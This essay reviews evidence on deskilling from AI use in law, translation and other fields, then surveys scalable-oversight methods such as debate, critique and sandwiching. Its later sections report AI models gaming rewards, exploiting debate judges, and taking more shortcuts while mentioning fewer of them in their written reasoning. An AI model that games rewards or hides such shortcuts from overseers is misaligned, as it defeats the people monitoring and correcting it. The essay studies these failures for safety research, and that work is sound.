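Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School called the evidence on deskilling "complicated" in Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). He contrasted the Minnesota trial with research in which people who had used AI performed worse and gave up sooner on later tasks.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in three experiments. In one, 201 American adults answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a college entrance exam. About half could use GPT-5 for five of the questions, but nobody could use it for the last three. Among the 168 people in the final analysis, those who had been given GPT-5 got 76% of the last three questions right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%.

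The participants probably put in less effort because they had got used to instant answers, an explanation Liu and colleagues also favour. A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget how to read. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect may have worn off by the next day. The participants also earned a flat fee, while the Minnesota students had a financial reason to keep trying.

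Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved learning for at least a week. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 63% and the others scored 56%. A week later the scores were about 55% and 50%. More of the AI group cheated on the first test, which the researchers estimate could explain up to a third of the first gap. But when both groups wrote essays without AI a week later, the AI group's were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

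The trials conflict less than they seem to. Minnesota's students and the undergraduates were later tested on the same material they had learned with AI, while Liu and colleagues used new questions. A student might understand one area of law better because AI explained it, yet be worse at reading the next unfamiliar case. People who check AI output for a living will mostly face unfamiliar cases, so the favourable results are weaker evidence about this skill than they first appear. The better essays are a partial exception, since writing clearly is a general skill.

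These two experiments are the closest evidence for historians, but no participant in either had to date a letter or decide whether to believe its author. Both experiments were also very short. Schwarcz considers long-term harm the biggest risk and says there are no data on it. His students will forget most of the contract law he teaches, so he mainly wants them to learn how to learn law.

### Translation students

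Most studies of translation students measure the texts they produce with a machine's help, not how well they translate without it afterwards. Zhang and Qian (2023), in *The impact of machine translation*, had ten second-year students in China translate one short news text from scratch and post-edit a machine translation of another. The post-edited texts scored lower on average than those translated from scratch (70.8 compared with 76.7) and contained more accuracy errors (17.9 compared with 14.4). Post-editing also didn't save significant time. The students made varied mistakes when translating from scratch, but tended to leave the same machine errors in place when post-editing. This suggests that beginners are poor at checking machine translations, but it doesn't show that using them made the students worse translators.

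*When Support Becomes Dependency* (Lien, 2025) studied 60 Vietnamese students who learned to translate, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT group did better, but it also used ChatGPT in the final assessment, so its results may partly reflect the tool's help rather than the students' skill. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) examined 20 students' corrections to a Spanish translation of a German text on inflation and found that terminology was the riskiest area. It covered only work done with AI, so it doesn't show how well the students would do without it.

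*A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) examined instead whether learning to translate makes people better at post-editing. The study followed master's students at the University of Szeged in Hungary, thirteen of whom post-edited a text at the start and end of their course. They made significantly fewer errors by the end, although their translation training included no specific teaching in post-editing. Terminology errors increased, however, possibly because students trusted the machine's terms or used poor online dictionaries.

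Students who couldn't decide whether a machine translation was acceptable tended to produce worse work. Lesznyák suggests that they need practice in judging machine output, and that doing more translation of their own might also help. The evidence is thin, because the study had 13 students and no untrained group for comparison, but it gives some support to the common belief that people learn to check work by doing it themselves.

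### Two comparisons from other fields

The best-known evidence that relying on AI weakens experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight these growths. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Contractor and Reyes describe the pattern as consistent with deskilling. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so a firmer conclusion would need a comparison with similar centres that had no AI.

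In a trial at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. On a later test without AI, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. Unlike the Minnesota students, these engineers did worse on the material that AI had helped them with, so the difference between familiar and new material can't explain all the conflicting results.

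Neither finding transfers easily to interpretation. A doctor has only a moment to spot a growth on a moving image, while a lawyer can reread a page as often as necessary. Quick visual detection may also fade faster than knowledge of contract law, though nobody has compared them. But hospitals can measure a decline because they record how often doctors find growths. Law firms and dioceses have no comparable figure, so a similar decline among lawyers or preachers could go unnoticed for years.

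### Concordances and databases

Earlier tools also made some interpretive skills unnecessary. A concordance lists every place where a word occurs in the Bible, so a preacher can use one to find a verse without knowing much of the text by heart. Legal databases replaced the printed digests that lawyers once used to trace a line of cases, and few young lawyers could now use those digests quickly. Both professions survived these changes and probably got better at finding relevant passages.

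This history is only partly reassuring. A preacher who uses a concordance still has to read the verses it lists. A lawyer can check a database result by reading the case, even without knowing how to use printed digests. But an AI summary can replace the reading, and a lawyer needs to be good at reading cases to tell whether the summary is right.

People can also use AI much as they use a concordance, to find passages that they then read. The historians who worked with Aeneas did this when they examined the parallel inscriptions it suggested. This use should harm reading skills far less, though it may weaken search skills.

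### Practices meant to protect skills

The best evidence supports asking AI for explanations instead of finished answers. In the largest experiment by Liu and colleagues, on fractions, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later got 65% of problems right without AI, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for people who had never had AI. In the undergraduate experiment, students who had AI do the work for them wrote better essays at the time but no better ones a week later. People in both experiments chose how to use AI, so the more motivated ones may have chosen to ask for explanations.

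A trial in Turkish high schools avoids this problem because the researchers decided which version of AI each student got. Students who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. A version that gave hints prevented part of the harm. Across 13 randomised experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and the losses often came from settings where it could do the practice for the learner. School maths is very different from scripture, but a theology student could also use AI for hints, such as by asking it what a Greek verb can mean before translating the verse.

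Carey Nieuwhof advises pastors to write the first draft before using AI. This guarantees some practice, but the Minnesota trial gives the advice mixed support. Students who used AI at the start did better later, while some who had written a strong memo on their own made it worse when they revised it with AI. The trial lasted only three hours, so it couldn't test the main argument for drafting first, that years of drafting build skill. It does suggest that a pastor who follows this advice should leave time to check AI's changes. The professors advise lawyers against using AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines.

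Universities can also require students to work without AI. The University of Texas law school changed its AI policy in 2026 to keep students from losing skills, according to Bloomberg Law. In translation, the question is older than ChatGPT. Svoboda surveyed European master's programmes about it in autumn 2022 for *From unrestricted access to pencil and paper*.

Some evidence on AI-free tests comes from competitive programming, another field outside interpretation. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied programmers' practice records for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent entrants who had reached a major contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards this pattern tended to do better without AI. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds had already excluded people who let AI do their practice for them. If so, AI-free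 tests can identify who has learned, but this doesn't show that they make anyone learn more. Lawyers and clergy also rarely face such tests after they qualify or are ordained, so the tests would not reveal a skill that fades later.

### Junior work

Law firms have traditionally trained junior lawyers by giving them routine work, such as reading contracts and checking citations, while clients paid for the hours. AI can now do much of this work, and under Opinion 512 firms may not bill clients for the hours it saves. A firm that wants a junior to read 30 cases for practice may have to absorb the cost, and the junior may then leave for a rival. Each firm has a reason to cut training, even though all will need experienced lawyers in ten years. Schwarcz admitted to being a little cynical when he said that many firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development.

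This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that firms are training fewer people. There don't seem to be figures for any of the four professions that separate AI's effect on junior hiring or training from other causes. A fall in hiring could be due to a weak economy, and even if hiring held steady, juniors might now be tidying AI drafts instead of reading cases. The Quebec survey suggests that training could suffer, since many translators were thinking of leaving because of AI, and experienced translators who leave can no longer train beginners. Schwarcz is more hopeful about young lawyers. He thinks AI could help those who struggle with difficult material understand it, and so contribute more in client meetings and oral arguments.

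One proposed remedy is to keep some review work for juniors even when AI or a senior colleague could do it faster. No trial has compared firms that do this with firms that don't. The translation studies suggest that review alone may not be enough. Zhang and Qian's beginners left many machine errors uncorrected, while the Szeged students got better at post-editing during a course that taught them to translate. Schwarcz and the American Historical Association both want students to learn the core skills before they rely on AI.

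A firm could have a junior lawyer research one issue in each brief without AI and then compare the result with AI's answer. If the two differed, the junior would have to work out which was right. The client would also get a check from someone who had researched the issue before seeing AI's answer.

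## What do these norms show about human oversight of AI reasoning at scale?

A junior lawyer who researches an issue before seeing AI's answer provides a good check on one brief. AI developers need to check far more work, and they use reviewers' judgements to train models as well as to catch mistakes. Scalable oversight also has to work on systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Several of the proposed methods resemble what courts and translators already do, so the professions' experience is some evidence of how well those methods might work.

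### Testing oversight with experts in reserve

Researchers can't tell whether a method of overseeing an AI worked if nobody can check the AI's answers. Bowman and colleagues get around this with "sandwiching", a design that Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get only sound medical advice from a model, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

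In a simplified version, participants had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of some 5,000 words. They got 48.6% right on their own and 76.8% when they could question the model, whose own best score was 66.9%. Readers with unlimited time get about 93.5%. The model dates from 2022, and the experimenters made the task easier by revealing the right answer after each question. They also excluded one of the five participants, who had scored 89% without help, because the design requires people who can't do the task alone.

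Participants did best when they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. They found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as the story's message, where it tended to invent things. When the group's combined answer was as confident as the scoring allowed, it was still wrong 12% of the time.

### Debate, critique and decomposition

Suppose a clerk has to decide whether *Harwick* requires a carrier to warn its customer at once, but has no time to read the whole decision. In a debate, one model argues that it does and quotes page 214. Another argues that it doesn't and quotes the passage four pages later where the court rejects that argument. They reply to each other for a few rounds, and the clerk picks a side after reading only a few sentences of the decision. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that training models to win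 these debates would make them more truthful, but that depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Critique needs only one answer, such as a model's summary of *Harwick*. A model lists possible faults in the summary, and the clerk checks each one against the text. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that such lists helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there were signs that even large models may have relevant knowledge that doesn't appear in their critiques. A clerk therefore can't treat a short list of faults as evidence that the summary is sound.

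Decomposition divides a task into pieces small enough to check. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied decomposition to whole books. The model summarises short sections, then summarises groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary is left. The researchers fixed the division in advance and trained the model on the smallest pieces first. A reviewer can then compare a chapter's summary with the section summaries below it, without rereading the chapter.

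This has the same weakness as the historian's argument about Thomas Hale, the miller whose burial date a model misread. Each level can match the one below it while an early mistake survives to the top. The summary may also drop a detail from the second chapter that matters only because of how the book ends. Splitting up *Harwick* could easily separate page 214 from the page where its claim is rejected.

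### Judging a debate about an unread story

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters who had read a story defended rival answers to a question about it. The judge, who had not read the story, saw only their arguments and short quotations that the website marked as verbatim. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

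Judges earned a score that rewarded honest doubt:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who was 90% sure after three extra rounds scored about −0.3 if right and −3.5 if wrong. Answering "50%" at the start scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with human debaters but −1.24 with a human adviser, so by this measure judges with an adviser would have done better to answer "50%" at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this result.

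*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story with AI debaters. The debater model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave 507 people a harder test. The debates were about scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

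| Study and debaters | Judges | Without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

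Debate worked better than a single adviser in every case except with GPT-4 in 2023. That model debated poorly, often repeating quotations it had already used, and it was also bad at misleading judges as an adviser. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them to pick the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human adviser did.

The latest result is the least impressive. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges, so their final accuracy of 58% isn't clearly better than guessing, though it is a real improvement on where they began. One likely reason for the weak result is that the debaters had no passage to quote. Judges in the story experiments could rely on a few verified sentences, while Carro's judges mostly had to weigh one assertion against another, and many also had a mistaken belief to overcome.

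Confidence was more useful in the story experiments too. When Khan and colleagues dropped every judgement made with less than 75% confidence, the 65% that remained were right 94% of the time. With the same cutoff in Carro's study, which scored confidence on a different scale, the remaining judgements were right 74% of the time. An overseer who sends only the doubtful cases to an expert would do well in Khan's setting and badly in Carro's.

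*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to accept the answer is consulting a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate when a lone adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate when two opposing debaters became more persuasive. If that pattern holds for chatbots, lawyers and clergy who consult one at a time will judge its answers less accurately as models get better at persuasion. The experiments exaggerate the danger, though, because the lone adviser argued for a wrong answer half of the time, which ordinary chatbots don't do.

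### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between unequal players and give each an Elo score, the rating that chess players use. In the standard formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They tried this on four games, including debate and a search for a hidden flaw in computer code. A player's score at a particular game rises with general ability only within a range. Below it the player is incompetent, and above it further ability makes no difference.

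According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the supervised system got stronger. Engels and colleagues also studied chains in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them have to succeed. If each of five steps succeeded 90% of the time, the chain would succeed only 59% of the time. They looked for the number of steps that balances these two effects by calculation.

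Such chains need AI judges, which varied a lot when Carro and colleagues tested them. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Stronger models released since then may judge better, but they will also be judging stronger debaters.

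Researchers have made some progress on using debate in training, its original purpose. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In another 2026 study they cite, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

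### Matching professional practices to methods

| Professional practice | Nearest AI method | What the practice assumes | Does AI meet the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing counsel | Debate | A motivated opponent of similar skill, and a competent judge | Mostly for the opponent, unreliably for an AI judge |
| Back-translation | Consistency checks | Two people make different mistakes | Poorly if one model does both jobs |
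| Citation | Verified quotations | Someone can open the source, and does | Well for the wording, partly for the meaning |
| Responsible signatory | None; a person or company stays accountable | The signatory can check the work and fears the penalty | Not for the model, and for a person only up to some volume |

Michael and colleagues also make the comparison with litigation, and they list criticisms of trials. The outcome can depend on which lawyer is more skilful, prosecutors usually have more money than defendants, and lawyers may surprise each other with evidence they kept secret. Using the same model on both sides removes most of the difference in skill and resources. But two copies of a model are likely to share gaps in knowledge, which is a problem courts don't have. If the model has never encountered the two appeal court decisions that refused to follow *Harwick*, neither side will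 mention them, though a lawyer at another firm might.

A motivated opponent can also miss things. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence, much as the opposing lawyers in *Noland* apparently failed to notice fabricated citations. In a third of the debates judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. Courts have rules against ending arguments this way, and a debate protocol could easily adopt one.

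Debate's effect is less clear when a question has no agreed answer. An opponent has every reason to reveal that *Harwick* is contested, so debate looks like a promising remedy for a disputed reading presented as settled. But a model assigned to oppose every claim could also make settled law look disputed. The story experiments can't measure either effect because they count one answer as correct. Even in those experiments, the debaters rated about 10% of the questions as completely arguable, although earlier readers had agreed unanimously on the answers. Judges of the debates on those questions had to guess what the question's author had in mind.

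Back-translation works only if the second translator doesn't repeat or silently repair the first one's mistake. The AI equivalent is to ask the model again and see whether the answers agree. Some of Bowman's participants did this by asking about each possible answer in a fresh conversation. Khan and colleagues ran the same AI judge several times on each debate and took the majority verdict. Three runs cut errors by 19%, and more runs didn't reduce them further. Repetition seems to remove a model's random errors but not the ones it makes every time.

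Letting copies of a model confer may be worse than having them vote. In Carro's panels of three identical AI judges that had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority switched sides 54% of the time and those in the majority 5%. Without a consensus rule, judges in a correct minority switched more often than those in a mistaken one. Discussion improved panels of seven judges from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly harmed panels of seven copies. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, so natural errors might spread differently. Discussion didn't help people, and the best human result in the study, 65.3%, came from combining their separate votes, weighted by confidence.

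This supports the Bible consultants' practice of asking a second speaker who hasn't seen the first back-translation. Using a different model for each step should also help, but less than it appears to, because most large models have probably been trained on the same English Bibles.

The evidence for citation is stronger. Khan and colleagues gave AI judges debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because the side defending the wrong answer could mislead more easily in prose. A lawyer who reads the case instead of the chatbot's explanation follows the same principle. However, some AI judges believed quotations that the system had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

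Verifying a quotation rules out two of the four kinds of error, nonexistent sources and misquotations, but it doesn't show what the writer left out. In 52% of the cases where a lone human adviser led the judge to the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. A clerk who sees only the argument on page 214 of *Harwick* won't learn that the court went on to reject it unless an opponent points this out or the clerk has time to read further.

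The technical methods have no close equivalent of the responsible signatory. The nearest is a rule in Irving's original proposal that a judge should vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes, though their judges mostly punished obvious lies anyway. Such a penalty can change a model through training, but it can't make the model answer for a particular document, so a person still has to.

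The value of a signature depends on how well the signatory checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates how often a check would pass a false claim when done properly from how often the person does it wrongly. Suppose the first rate is 10% and the second 15%. A false claim then gets through one round of checking at most 25% of the time, and three independent rounds less than 2% of the time. This guarantee is only as good as the two rates. Each application needs its own, and law firms and dioceses don't know theirs.

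### Stated reasoning as a form of disclosure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers can learn something from this reasoning about how the answer was produced, as they can from a lawyer's declaration that AI drafted paragraphs 20 to 30, but either account may be incomplete.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what can happen when training acts directly on this written reasoning. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, for signs that the model was taking shortcuts to a high score. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Shortcut language became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without training pressure on the reasoning, mentions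 stayed roughly constant.

If the signs of shortcuts rose in proportion to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The professions have a similar difficulty. Very few people disclose that they used AI, and those who do lose some of their readers' trust. The causes differ, since a lawyer chooses not to disclose, whereas training made certain sentences rarer in a model's reasoning. But the remedy may be the same: penalise the fault, not the admission. Florida's rule does this by punishing a false citation regardless of who or what wrote it.

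However, not punishing admissions doesn't guarantee that people or models will make them. Canada's Federal Court promised not to hold declarations against anyone and still received almost none. When training began in Google's run, the model was already failing to mention about one in nine of the shortcuts it took. Cheng also notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher than all current models on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. Readers can infer less from what that reasoning omits when a model has more control over it.

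### Proofs and statutes

Programs can verify mathematical proofs in a way that they mostly can't verify interpretations. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the program doesn't need to read the proof, even if it is thousands of pages long and a machine wrote it. Because the program checks each step against the rules, fluent writing can't hide an error, and no person has to sign off on the proof.

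People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top matches what mathematicians meant by the problem. This takes interpretation, but the statement may be only a page long, and specialists can agree on it before anyone looks at the proof.

No such program exists for the claim that a policy covering "landscaping" covers a trampoline. A programmer could write code that applies the policy the same way every time, but would first have to decide what "landscaping" includes, which was the whole dispute in *Snell*. Even judging whether a quotation supports a claim depends on conventions that lawyers share but have never fully written down.

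This difference affects which oversight methods are likely to work. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of an AI's reasoning instead of just the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a step often has a verifiable answer. Open-ended work often has no such answers, and the survey says it is too early to rank oversight methods there. A system's success on proofs is therefore weak evidence that people can supervise its reading of a treaty.

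### Why the professions may be a poor guide

Professional norms developed around people working at human speed. A lawyer can check 30 citations in an afternoon. If a system produced 10,000 a day and each took five minutes to check, a firm would need more than 100 people working full time just to confirm that the cases exist and contain the quoted words. Requiring a signature doesn't give the firm the staff to do this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers code and experiments, where the volume is greater still, and reports no known literature on extending human oversight to so much output.

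The norms also assume the kinds of mistakes people make. Two translators usually go wrong in different places, and a careless brief often looks careless, whereas copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes in well-written prose. Deliberate deception is a further problem, because courts can punish it but still rely on most lawyers being honest and afraid of losing their licence. Khan and colleagues warn that developers had already tuned the models in their debates towards honesty, and that it is unclear whether debate would work with a deceptive model.

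The norms also depend on being able to hold someone responsible. A judge who finds that a brief cites a case that doesn't exist knows which lawyer signed it. But if an automated system of many agents misreads a regulation and acts on it, the user, the company that set up the system and the company that trained the model can each blame the others. A law could make one of them responsible in advance, as the signature rules do for briefs. However, a signature deters carelessness because the signer could have checked the work, which isn't possible when the output is too large or too difficult.

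These objections are good reasons not to copy the professions' rules, but weaker reasons to ignore their record, especially their failures. American courts have motivated opposing lawyers, trained judges, searchable databases and real penalties, yet lawyers still cite cases that don't exist, which is the easiest of the four errors to catch. An AI company that relied on a named reviewer to approve work in bulk, with no opponent and no database, should expect to do worse.

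Most of those failures happened because nobody did the check, though, not because the check didn't work. Lawyers skipped it because they were busy or trusted the tool. Software can look up every citation, so AI systems could meet a stricter standard on that kind of check than the professions have. Reviewers could then spend their time on whether the source supports the claim and who disagrees.
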